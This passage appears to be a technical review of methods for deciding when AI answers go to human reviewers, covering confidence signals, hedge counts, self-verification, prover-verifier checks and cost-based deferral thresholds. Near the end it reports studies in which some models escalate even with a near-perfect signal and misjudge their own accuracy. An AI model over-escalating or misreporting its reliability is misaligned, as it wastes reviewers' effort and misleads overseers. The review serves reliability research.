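A second signal adds little if it flags the same errors as the first. *The Confident Liar* (2026) compared confidence, measured from token probabilities, with a judge model's ratings of reasoning in debates between AI agents. The average correlation was 0.335 for the agent that argued in support and 0.177 for the one that argued against, so the two signals were related but far from identical. These figures use whichever confidence measure had the strongest correlation in each set, so a typical measure would probably correlate less with the ratings. But a low correlation doesn't show that the second signal catches errors the first misses, because random numbers would also correlate weakly with the first.

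A model's confidence can also barely change when it has less evidence, even though an evidence check would detect the difference. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), cutting the number of video frames from 18 to 6 changed the model's confidence by less than 6%. But error rates at the same confidence threshold stayed similar, so confident answers weren't noticeably less reliable with fewer frames. Sending answers to a human because they rested on fewer frames would have added reviews without targeting errors.

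Medical researchers have studied the same problem with pairs of diagnostic tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the either-signal rule as "believe the positive", which means a patient counts as positive if either test is positive. The rule finds the most cases when the two tests miss different patients, and it raises the fewest extra false alarms when both tests wrongly flag the same healthy people.

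In the first worked example, low confidence flags 70 of the 128 wrong answers and poor explanations flag 80. If the two signals were independent among wrong answers, together they would flag about 106. They flag only 100, because both signals flag the same 50 errors.

Among the 872 right answers, low confidence flags 130 and poor explanations flag 120, but the two checks together flag only 200 because 50 answers fail both. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives a general upper limit for the combined test's false-positive rate, which is the sum of the two separate rates. In the example, the separate rates are 14.9% and 13.8%, and the combined rate is 22.9%.

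The either-signal rule can also save computation. Every low-confidence answer goes to review anyway, so the gate only has to score the explanations of the other 800. But while a team is collecting labelled cases, it should score every explanation. Fanshawe and colleagues point out that regression methods generally need both test results for everyone, and that running the second test on only some people can bias estimates of how well the tests work.

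### Choosing or fitting the weights

A weighted sum needs sensible weights and comparable scales. If stated confidence only runs from 0.90 to 1.00 while explanation scores run from 0.20 to 0.90, the explanation score almost entirely determines the ranking when the weights are equal. A team can first put the scores on a common scale, for example by converting both to z-scores, but it still has to choose the weights.

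*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) converted agreement among samples, token probabilities and judge ratings to scores from 0 to 1, then used data to tune the weights for averaging them. The best single score depended on the model and dataset, which is a good reason not to copy weights from another system.

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) compared this weighted average with three fitted alternatives: logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. The study used four models from Google and OpenAI on nine datasets covering short answers, code and long factual texts. Each method learned to predict whether an answer, or a single claim in a long text, was wrong. The inputs included stated confidence, agreement among ten extra samples and token probabilities, but no rating of an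 explanation. Ye and Durrett's calibrator, which combined answer probabilities with word overlap, is closer to what a team would need here.

The best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 model-dataset pairs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, it raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.882 on one mathematics dataset and from 0.845 to 0.863 on short factual questions. Chauhan and colleagues chose the best single score using the test data, which made that score harder to beat. But they also report only the best of four combinations, so a team that must choose one in advance may gain less.

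The results suggest that variety matters more than the number of signals. Combinations of six token-probability scores beat the best single one in only 11 of 20 cases, while combinations of scores that need only the model's text output did so in 19 of 20. Chauhan and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the token-probability scores being too similar. An explanation score is more likely to help if it checks something other than the model's certainty, such as whether a cited article exists.

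They recommend logistic regression as the default because it performed well throughout, and its performance often levelled off after 100 to 200 labelled responses. Random forests sometimes did better but usually needed 300 to 500. On one mathematics dataset, the weighted average levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.80 to 0.86, while random forests reached 0.90. This may be because random forests can learn interactions that a weighted average can't represent.

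A team with an accurate model may need more labels than these figures suggest. If 5% of answers are wrong, 200 labelled cases will contain only about ten errors, too few to estimate several weights reliably, let alone an interaction. Chauhan and colleagues argue that fitting the weights requires almost no extra labelling, because a team already needs labels to find out which single score works best.

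Weights can carry over between similar tasks. When the researchers trained a combination on one dataset and tested it on another of the same kind, it beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases, and AUROC never fell by more than 0.03. They did not test transfer between different kinds of task or between models. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) suggests caution about changing tasks. Across the specialised decision models it tested, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model for only 15%. On one type of task, GPT-6 Luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 0.55 to 0.95, so a combination trained on other tasks could rely far too heavily on its confidence.

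### An either-signal rule for orthopaedic notes

Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, built an either-signal rule with three signals. A classifier sorts clinical notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories, such as spinal or hip problems. The system defers a case if any of these conditions holds:

- The classifier's confidence is below 0.60.
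- A list of symptoms reviewed by doctors doesn't support the predicted category.
- The language of the note looks risky, for example because it mixes scripts abnormally.

The researchers chose the 0.60 threshold on separate validation data and then tested the rule on 5,000 notes. Accepting every prediction was 71.5% accurate. The full rule accepted 72.3% of the predictions, and 84.4% of those were right. It deferred about 1,385 cases, and the model's predictions were wrong in 861 of them. A policy that used only confidence accepted 75.0% of the predictions, and 80.2% of those were right.

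The small difference in coverage can't explain the full rule's lower selective risk. The confidence policy accepted 3,750 predictions, about 743 of them wrong. To match the full rule's coverage, it would have to defer another 135. Even if all 135 were errors, about 608 of the remaining 3,615 predictions would be wrong, a selective risk of 16.8%, compared with 15.6% for the full rule.

That lead is also hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't isolate what the evidence check added. With the same settings, a rule that defers on any of three signals can't accept more cases than a rule that uses only one of them. Yet the full rule accepted 72.3% of cases, while the policy based on language risk accepted 70.0%. Ali and colleagues explain that they configured the policies independently.

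The classifier's accuracy on the test sample is also puzzling. It was 71.5% on the sample's 5,000 notes, which the researchers describe as a random selection from the full test set, but 87.9% on the full set, averaged across languages. With a sample that large, chance would normally move the figure by about one point at most. The researchers treat the sample as a stress test and don't explain the difference.

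The system also differs from the gates discussed so far because its classifier writes no explanation. The confidence signal is the classifier's probability, and the evidence check compares the note with a fixed list. The system is therefore better evidence for checking an answer against outside facts than for scoring a model's reasons.

### A composite score for network faults

Henry, Pradhan and Popovic (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures*, used a weighted sum with an override. Their system, PROBE, diagnoses Wi-Fi faults from packet captures, which are records of the messages (called frames) sent between devices. One model analyses each capture three times, and a second model produces its own diagnosis. A third model, the reconciler, compares their diagnoses with the capture and writes the final one.

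The researchers left stated confidence out of the score because it was exactly 0.95 in 71% of cases and had an AUROC of only 0.57. Their composite score, R, uses evidence and agreement instead:

R = 0.75 × (0.40E + 0.30F + 0.30V) + 0.25A

E, evidence validity, is the share of cited frames that exist in the capture multiplied by the share of evidence items that the model marks as supporting its verdict. F measures how far the three runs agree on the key frames, and V measures how far they agree on the verdict. A measures agreement with the second model. If every cited frame exists but the model marks only half of the evidence items as supporting its verdict, E is 0.5. With F = 0.4, V = 0.67 and A = 0.5, the composite is about 0.52.

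The system sends a diagnosis to a person if R is below 0.70. A veto also sends the case to a person, whatever the value of R, if the reconciler's diagnosis conflicts with the majority verdict of the three runs.

In tests on 103 cases, the composite scores ranged from 0.075 to 0.625, so the 0.70 threshold would have sent every case to review. The reported "auto-accept" rate of 96% is the share of final diagnoses that were correct, not the share of cases that passed the threshold.

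A lower threshold wouldn't have solved the problem, because the composite barely ranked correct diagnoses above wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.55 for the diagnoses chosen by majority vote, a quarter of which were wrong. It was 0.41 for the reconciler's diagnoses, but that figure is very uncertain because only four of them were wrong.

Henry and colleagues identify two causes. The prompt often failed to get the model to mark evidence as supporting a verdict of "no issue" or "insufficient evidence", which lowered E even when the cited frames were real. The runs also sometimes agreed on "no issue" when there was a fault, and that agreement raised the score. Every capture in the test set contained a confirmed fault, so agreement on "no issue" was always wrong, though it would often be right in ordinary use, where some captures are normal. The researchers set the weights by hand. A model fitted to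 labelled captures, both faulty and normal, could have learned how much weight to give agreement.

The veto would probably also have created a lot of unnecessary review work. The majority vote missed the fault in 52 of 104 cases, while the reconciler was usually right. Sending every conflict between them to a person would therefore have put about half the cases in the queue, most of which the reconciler had already diagnosed correctly.

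## Whether the second signal beats confidence alone

A second score helps only if it catches errors that stated confidence misses. Ye and Durrett's word-overlap score improved selective prediction in one experiment, but their baseline was the model's answer probabilities, not its stated confidence. More recent studies come closer to the comparison a team needs, but most measure something other than explanation quality.

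### Counting hedges and checks

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, tested a second signal that requires little more than counting words. They count the hedges in a reasoning trace, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", and the phrases that signal checking, such as "verify" and "let me check". If a trace has h hedges and v checks, its hedge-to-verify ratio is:

ratio = h / (v + 1)

A trace with six hedges and two checks has a ratio of 2, while one with six hedges and no checks has a ratio of 6. The idea is that doubt matters less when the model checks its work.

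Models express doubt in different words, so the researchers built separate word lists for each model. They started from words that several language models associated with hedging or checking, then searched 90 of the target model's traces for common phrases with similar meanings. Building the lists didn't require knowing which answers were right.

The SelfDoubt score adds the ratio to stated confidence after putting both on a common scale:

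score = (average ratio − ratio) / s₁ + (confidence − average confidence) / s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the ratio and the confidence. Suppose a model's ratio averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and its confidence averages 85% with a standard deviation of 10 points. An answer with a ratio of 2 and a confidence of 95% scores −0.5 + 1, or 0.5, which is slightly better than average. Since high confidence raises the score, the score is a weighted sum of the two signals rather than a measure of the mismatch between them.

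Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three multiple-choice datasets, with up to 300 questions from each. The average AUROC was 0.745 for stated confidence and 0.790 for SelfDoubt. SelfDoubt did better in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). Averaged over all coverage levels, accuracy among accepted answers was 87.7% with stated confidence and 89.9% with SelfDoubt.

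Averaging each model's three results shows where the improvement came from:

| Model | Confidence alone | Confidence and trace length | SelfDoubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.840 | 0.812 | 0.836 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 0.838 | 0.829 | 0.841 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.798 | 0.839 | 0.810 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 0.777 | 0.792 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.729 | 0.734 | 0.788 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.646 | 0.709 | 0.774 |
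| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.590 | 0.713 | 0.687 |

About 90% of the total gain came from the three models whose stated confidence was worst at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. For the other four, SelfDoubt changed AUROC by between −0.004 and +0.014. A team whose model already states useful confidence can therefore expect little from counting hedges. There would be even less to gain on easy questions like those in the TriviaQA audit, where confidence alone scored about 0.95.

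### Accepting traces without hedges

In the SelfDoubt study, 25% of traces contained no hedges, and 96.1% of the answers in those traces were right. Pandey and colleagues checked the 54 answers in this group that the benchmarks had marked wrong. They attributed 30 to grading problems or faulty answer keys and 16 to ambiguous questions, which left eight real errors. One answer marked wrong was "period", where the answer key listed "row number on periodic table", which means the same thing.

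That correction would put the error rate at 0.6%, but one person did the checking and looked only at apparent errors in this group. The same kinds of grading mistake probably affect the other answers, so this group's corrected rate isn't comparable with the uncorrected rate for the others.

The researchers turned the result into a two-stage gate that first accepts every answer whose trace has no hedges, then accepts any other answer with an above-average SelfDoubt score. The gate accepted 70.7% of answers, and 89.7% of those were right, compared with about 80.5% of all answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 293 would go to reviewers, including about 122 errors, and about 73 errors would remain among the accepted answers.

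The 9.2-point improvement over accepting every answer doesn't show what the hedges added, because any useful gate would beat that baseline. A more informative comparison keeps the first stage fixed and changes only the score used in the second. Among answers whose traces contained hedges, SelfDoubt had an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.718 for stated confidence.

The first stage failed on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only seven of its 775 traces contained no hedges, and four of those seven answers were right. Gemini's provider returns summaries of the traces, which contained too few usable phrases to build good word lists. Claude's and Grok's traces were also summaries, but the first stage accepted about half of their answers, with accuracies of 98.1% and 94.8%. A team therefore can't assume that the method will work with a provider's summaries.

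Even where the method works, it measures how much doubt the model expresses, not whether its reasoning is sound. A model that cites the wrong article of Saudi law with high confidence and no hedging gets a perfect ratio. The eight real errors in the no-hedge group had an average stated confidence of 97.8%, so a confidence threshold would probably have missed them too. Catching them would require checking the claims in the trace.

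### Trace length as a signal and a confound

The middle column of the table above shows an even simpler method, which combines stated confidence with trace length and treats longer traces as less reliable. Its average AUROC was 0.775. SelfDoubt scored 0.014 higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Adding trace length to confidence therefore achieved about two-thirds of SelfDoubt's improvement over confidence alone.

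With full traces, SelfDoubt beat the length method in 9 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.032 (p = 0.026), but with summarized traces it lost 6 of 9.

SelfDoubt has a larger lead in average accuracy over all coverages, at 89.9% compared with 87.9% for the length method, but about four-fifths of that lead comes from one combination, Gemini on the BBH reasoning dataset. The length method's results there are hard to reconcile, with a good AUROC of 0.770 but an average accuracy of only 37%. Without that combination, SelfDoubt's lead shrinks to about 0.4 points.

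Length is a problem for any score based on the text of a trace. Hard questions tend to produce both more errors and longer traces, and a longer trace has more room for hedges, corrections and unsupported claims. A score can therefore predict errors just because it rises with length. Here is a hypothetical example with 2,000 answers:

| | Flagged by the score | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Short traces** | 100 answers, 5 wrong (5%) | 900 answers, 45 wrong (5%) |
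| **Long traces** | 900 answers, 315 wrong (35%) | 100 answers, 35 wrong (35%) |
| **All traces** | 1,000 answers, 320 wrong (32%) | 1,000 answers, 80 wrong (8%) |

Overall, flagged answers are four times as likely to be wrong as unflagged ones. But among traces of similar length, the flag provides no information about whether an answer is wrong. Deferring the 1,000 longest traces to a human would catch 350 errors, compared with 320 using the flag.

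A gate can still use a score like this, because it finds errors. But a word count could work better and takes almost no computation, and the score's success wouldn't be evidence that explanation quality predicts errors. A team can find out what a score adds by including trace length in the baseline, as Pandey and colleagues did, or by comparing answers whose traces are about equally long.

Length alone isn't a dependable signal either. Its AUROC in the SelfDoubt experiments ranged from 0.524 to 0.827, and Zellinger and Thomson's length-based gate helped one model but not another.

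### Whether certainty fits the reasoning

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, come closest to measuring mismatch. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 language and vision-language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They then used GPT-4o to check each trace for behaviours such as planning, correcting a mistake or expressing doubt.

One of these behaviours is "confidence calibration", used here in an unusual sense. The judge assesses each trace on its own, marking the behaviour as present if the certainty the model expresses fits the strength of its reasoning, and as absent if the model is clearly overconfident or underconfident.

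For each behaviour b, the researchers calculated what they call Behavioral Lift:

lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

Language models answered correctly 99.6% of the time when their confidence matched their explanation and 20.0% of the time when it didn't. For vision-language models, the figures were 98.8% and 26.7%. Seven larger, more capable models showed the same pattern on graduate-level science questions, with 99.9% and 22.0%.

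The judge found a mismatch in 3,920 of the 8,282 language-model traces. If these numbers are taken at face value, sending those traces to a human reviewer would catch all but about 17 of the roughly 3,150 errors.

A deployed gate couldn't be expected to come close to this result, because the judge had seen the correct answer. If a judge knows that an answer is wrong, even a careful and confident argument for it will look overconfident.

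The labels suggest that this happened. By definition, weak reasoning presented with suitable doubt counts as a good fit, even if the answer is wrong. The judge found explicit uncertainty in 30.8% of the language models' wrong traces, so a fair number of them should have qualified, but it found a good fit in only 0.6%. Some hesitant traces may have ended in a confident conclusion, but that is unlikely to explain nearly all of the gap.

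There is some evidence that the label captures more than correctness. The judge found a good fit in 95.9% of the language-model traces it considered sound, but in only 3.4% of those it considered lucky guesses, meaning right answers with faulty reasoning. However, the same judge assigned both labels while looking at the correct answer, so they aren't independent.

To test robustness, Nyandwi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of three other judge models, checked 120 traces by hand, and added random labelling errors. None of these tests measures how well the label predicts errors when the judge hasn't seen the correct answer.

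They also tested whether question difficulty could explain the result. If models reason soundly on easy questions and badly on hard ones, any measure of good reasoning will predict accuracy. They had two versions of Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times, then compared attempts at the same problem. The table shows how much more accurate the attempts with each behaviour were, in percentage points:

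| Behaviour | Reasoning version | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Uses suitable domain knowledge | +59.6 | +72.8 |
| Certainty fits the reasoning | +30.5 | +51.8 |
| Corrects an earlier step | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Expresses uncertainty | +0.6 | −9.4 |

Difficulty therefore can't explain the whole effect. But the judge knew the answers here too, so these figures don't show how well a gate would work.

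The label also has the same flaw as the absolute gap, because it counts a weak argument with low certainty as a good fit. A gate would need separate scores from the judge for certainty and reasoning.

### What expressed uncertainty adds

Leaked answers are less of a concern for the finding on expressed uncertainty, because a judge can recognise "I'm not sure" without knowing whether the answer is right. Language models were correct in 51.4% of the traces that expressed uncertainty and 65.3% of those that didn't. Reviewing every trace that expressed uncertainty would cover 24% of answers and catch 31% of the errors. Reviewing the same number of answers at random would catch 24% of the errors, so a yes-or-no flag for doubt is only slightly better than chance.

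Across attempts at the same problem by the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, expressed uncertainty made no difference to accuracy. This suggests that hedging is mostly a sign that a question is hard, and a much weaker sign that a particular attempt is wrong. A gate has to choose among different questions, so knowing which ones are hard is still useful. That may be why the hedge-to-verify ratio can work without measuring the quality of the reasoning.

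The amount of hedging also depends on the model and the prompt. On the six benchmarks, reasoning models hedged in 25% to 85% of their responses, compared with 4% to 28% for the other models. In a separate experiment, Nyandwi and colleagues told the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step. On 500 mathematics problems, the share of traces with hedging rose from 55.0% to 97.6%, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. Because nearly every trace contained hedging, it could no longer be used to distinguish between answers. Asking a model for more doubt is therefore a poor way to strengthen hedging as a signal.

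### Asking the model whether its answer is right

Another possible second signal is the model's own assessment of its finished answer. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions, then read each question again with its chosen answer and judged whether that answer was correct. The score was the probability it gave to "True" rather than "False".

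Phalod compared this score with two measures of the probability the model assigned to the option's text. One averages the log-probabilities of the option's tokens, and the other adds them up. Both come from the original answering pass, so they don't need another call to the model.

Self-verification worked well for three of the five models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, it had an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.555 for the averaged score and 0.753 for the summed score. But the best method depended on the share of answers the gate accepted. When the gate accepted half, 12.1% of the accepted answers were wrong with self-verification and 14.8% with the summed score. When it accepted 80%, the error rates were 27.1% with self-verification and 23.5% with the summed score. The summed score was also used to select the answers it ranked, so some of the difference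 may come from better answers rather than better ranking.

Results were weaker on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Qwen2.5-7B's self-verification had an AUROC of 0.667, below the 0.742 for the sum. TinyLlama's self-verification had an AUROC of 0.363, so it usually gave higher confidence to wrong answers than to right ones. A model that repeats a misconception in its answer will probably also rate that answer as correct when it checks it.

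One of the failures may come from how the model was tested. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B was trained to write long reasoning traces, but here it had to score the options directly. It got only 27.8% of ARC-Challenge right, close to guessing, so its poor self-verification is weak evidence of how it would perform in normal use.

Phalod doesn't compare self-verification with stated confidence, and the model never examines an explanation. The study is therefore mostly useful as a warning that the choice of baseline can change the result. Self-verification looked much better than one simple score, but the results were mixed against another that took equally little compute.

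### Making the model defend its answer

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, do test the explanation. In their prover-verifier deliberation, one model defends an answer and another questions it:

1. The prover chooses an answer and supports it with three to five claims that can be checked separately.
2. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim.
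3. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim and may change its answer. The verifier then decides again, up to a fixed number of rounds.
4. The system treats the answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, on 198 graduate-level science questions. Neither model received special training, unlike those in Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier games. The system accepted 77% of the answers, and 15.8% of those were wrong. When the verifier had to make at least one challenge, the system accepted 65% of the answers, and 10.1% of those were wrong.

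Agreement among eight attempts did better. All eight gave the same answer on 72% of the questions, and only 8.5% of those answers were wrong. This took eight calls per question, compared with about six for the stricter deliberation. The majority vote also made fewer errors across all the questions, 33 instead of 40, which accounts for part of its lead.

However, the two methods made different mistakes, which is some of the best evidence that checking an argument can add information. The eight attempts agreed on 142 questions and were wrong on 12 of them. Deliberation did not accept the answer on 35 of the 142, including 8 of the 12 errors. Sending 35 at random to review would have caught about three errors. These are small numbers, and running both methods takes about 14 calls per question. The first signal was agreement between attempts, and the main comparisons don't include stated confidence,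 so the added value over a low-compute confidence gate is unknown.

How well deliberation works depends on the verifier's knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same pair of Claude models got 15.2% of the accepted answers right and 22.3% of the others, so a gate using this verdict would have sent the more accurate group to reviewers. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the verifier, Haiku, challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. With GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, 59.0% of accepted answers were right, compared with 31.0% of the rest.

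A verifier can also be too strict. When Gemini 3.1 Pro defended its answers to the science questions against the smaller Flash-Lite, 97.3% of the answers Flash-Lite accepted were right, but so were 90.7% of those it did not accept. Reviewers would have received 43% of all the answers and found errors in fewer than one in ten of them.

### Combining confidence with agreement

The clearest gain over stated confidence comes from a signal that ignores the explanation. Del and colleagues gave equal weight to the two scores that come from repeated attempts:

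score = 0.5 × agreement + 0.5 × average confidence

With two attempts, agreement is 1 if the answers match and 0.5 if they don't. If stated confidence is 90%, matching answers score 0.95 and conflicting ones score 0.70.

One extra attempt was enough for most of the improvement. The table shows average AUROC across three reasoning models:

| Subject | Confidence, one attempt | Confidence, eight attempts | Agreement, eight attempts | Both, two attempts |
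|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

In every subject group, two attempts with both signals beat eight attempts with either one alone. The exact weights hardly mattered as long as both signals were included. The two signals were also least correlated when there were few attempts, which fits the finding that most of the gain came from the second attempt.

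A second attempt roughly doubles the computation per answer, and it won't catch a mistake the model makes both times. But it improved on a single confidence rating by 0.06 to 0.13, compared with SelfDoubt's average of 0.044. The two studies used different models and questions, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason to test any explanation check that needs an extra model call against simply asking the question again.

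One of Del and colleagues' second-pass prompts is closer to an explanation score because it asked the model to judge whether the steps of its trace were valid and consistent. In all three subject groups, this rating's AUROC was within 0.02 of the AUROC for confidence stated with the answer. But the researchers used the rating in place of stated confidence and didn't combine the two, so it could still catch errors that stated confidence misses.

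### Training a classifier on whole traces

A team could also train a classifier to predict errors from the trace, so that it learns which features are useful. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, using a benchmark of 347,496 traces from six open-weight reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. They trained more than ten kinds of estimator on questions from ten datasets and tested them on six others, which covered medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning.

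Classifiers that used the text of the whole trace discriminated best, with an average AUROC of 0.672. More elaborate estimators used the models' internal states and the structure of the reasoning. They had the lowest calibration error, at 0.148, but didn't reliably rank answers better than simpler estimators did.

An AUROC of 0.672 is low for a classifier with so much training data, probably partly because the test questions came from datasets the classifiers had never seen. Ahtisham and colleagues' classifier looked more promising, but it was tested only on more examples of the task it was trained on. A team should therefore train on its own cases and not expect a general-purpose error detector to transfer.

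Some details of the benchmark may also have lowered the results. The researchers limited each response to 4,096 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model on a hard problem. They also chose between versions of each estimator using a mix of discrimination and calibration, although a gate needs only discrimination. They included stated confidence as a competing method, but testing whether a trace classifier catches errors that confidence misses would require combining the two and comparing the result with confidence alone.

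### What each study tests

These studies are easy to cite as support for checking confidence against explanations, but they test different claims:

| Study | Second signal | Adds it to stated confidence? | Assesses the reasoning? | Measures mismatch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and colleagues | Hedges and checks in the trace | Yes | No | No |
| Del and colleagues | Agreement between attempts | Yes | No | No |
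| Phalod | The model's verdict on its answer | No | No | No |
| Sedoc and colleagues | A verifier's verdict on the argument | No | Yes | No |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | A classifier's prediction from the trace | No | Only indirectly | No |
| Nyandwi and colleagues | Fit between certainty and reasoning | No | Yes, knowing the answer | Yes, knowing the answer |

The first two studies show that a second signal can improve on stated confidence, but neither study's signal measures explanation quality. Sedoc and colleagues show that checking an argument can catch errors that agreement misses, but not whether it would also catch errors that stated confidence misses at the same coverage.

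Only Nyandwi and colleagues measure a gap between confidence and explanation, and their judge knew the correct answers. The SelfDoubt results offer indirect evidence against subtracting confidence, as the gap rule does. In all 21 combinations of model and dataset, right answers tended to have higher stated confidence than wrong ones, with AUROCs from 0.532 to 0.918. These figures cover all answers together, so the pattern might not hold among poorly explained ones.

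A direct test would take fairly little work, because Nyandwi and colleagues have released their prompts, code and annotations. Another team could repeat the labelling without showing the judge the correct answer. The judge would score the strength of the reasoning, and the model's stated confidence would be the other score. Researchers could then compare two gates at the same coverage, one using confidence and trace length and one that adds the reasoning score. If the second gate did better, explanation quality would add information beyond confidence and trace length. An interaction term between confidence and the reasoning score would then test whether the mismatch itself is a warning sign.

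## Setting the threshold and testing the gate

Any score needs a threshold, and a badly chosen one can cancel any benefit from adding a second signal. The simplest way to choose the threshold is to compare the cost of an error with the cost of a review.

### The cost rule

Suppose an accepted error costs w and a review costs r. If an answer has probability p of being right, accepting it costs (1 − p)w on average, while reviewing it costs r. Review is cheaper when r is less than (1 − p)w, which gives the rule:

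defer when p < 1 − r/w

If an error costs $200 and a review costs $10, the threshold is 1 − 10/200, or 0.95. Accepting an answer with a 93% chance of being right costs $14 on average, so a $10 review is worth it. At 97%, accepting costs $6 on average, which is less than the cost of the review.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which uses a cost-based threshold for content moderation, estimates the cost of review by multiplying reviewers' time by their hourly pay. The cost of an error is harder to estimate, and it can vary between answers from the same model. If a review costs $10, the threshold is 0.50 when an error costs $20 and 0.995 when an error costs $2,000.

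This version of the rule assumes that reviewers fix every error. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, drops that assumption. If a share h of reviewed cases are still wrong afterwards, a review really costs r + hw, and the rule becomes:

defer when p < 1 − h − r/w

With a reviewer error rate of h = 0.03, the threshold in the $200 example falls from 0.95 to 0.92. It can never exceed 1 − h, however expensive errors are, because above that point review would introduce more errors than it removed. The error rate should be measured on deferred cases, since people may struggle with the same questions as the model.

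If reviewers don't have time for every case the rule defers, they should start with the cases where review saves the most, which aren't always those most likely to be wrong. A 5% chance of error on a $2,000 payment is an expected loss of $100, while a 20% chance of error on a $200 payment is an expected loss of $40, so reviewers should check the $2,000 payment first.

### Why the rule needs a calibrated probability

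When the number of reviews is fixed, a gate needs only a good ranking of cases. The cost rule also determines how many cases to review, so a score of 0.95 has to mean a 95% chance of being right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that a constant bias in the probabilities shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. If a model overstates its chances by five points, a gate set at 0.95 accepts answers with as little as a 90% chance of being right. Accepting an answer with a true probability of 92% saves a $10 review but carries an expected loss of $16.

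To use a raw gap score, C − Q, in the cost rule, a team has to convert it to a probability, either by grouping labelled cases by gap and finding the share of right answers in each group, or by fitting a logistic regression. But this conversion gives the same probability to all answers with the same gap. In the earlier worked example with 1,000 answers, confident answers with good explanations and unconfident answers with poor ones would both get a probability of about 90%, although 96% of the first group and 50% of the second are right.

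Here is what each gate would cost in that example, with $200 errors and $10 reviews:

| Gate | Reviewers fix every error | 3% of reviewed cases stay wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Converted gap | $10,000 (1,000 reviews) | $16,000 (1,000 reviews) |
| Confidence alone | $10,000 (1,000 reviews) | $14,800 (200 reviews) |
| Fitted combination | $8,600 (300 reviews) | $10,400 (300 reviews) |

If reviewers fix every error, the confidence gate sends everything to review, because even its high-confidence answers are right only 92.75% of the time. The fitted combination uses the explanation score to identify the 700 answers that are safe enough to accept. An explanation score can therefore save money by letting good answers skip review, as well as by catching bad ones.

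### Letting the model decide when to escalate

Agents often decide for themselves whether to escalate, since acting without asking is a decision not to. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models from four families make this decision. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher.

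Each test had two turns. In the first turn, the model made a prediction and gave a one-sentence reason. The prompt usually included a signal of known accuracy, such as the fact that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. By varying the signal's accuracy, the researchers estimated each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

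The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A figure above 100% comes from extending a fitted line and suggests that the model would usually escalate even with a perfect signal. Under the cost rule, a threshold of 53% makes sense only if an error costs about twice as much as a review. GPT-5-nano's threshold was 91%, which suits errors that cost about 11 times as much as a review. Neither a model's family nor its size predicted its threshold.

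The researchers also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated without a signal. These estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan applications and 27 points too high on some toxic comments.

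The researchers then tried telling two models that an error cost four times as much as escalating, which makes the best threshold 75%. The table shows how often the models' decisions matched the cost rule:

| Model | Signal only | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

It worked better to fine-tune the model, Qwen3.5-9B, on examples of how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. For example, 80% accuracy and a ratio of 4 give 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is below 1, so the model should act. After training, its decisions matched the rule 98% to 100% of the time, even on the film task, which wasn't in the training data.

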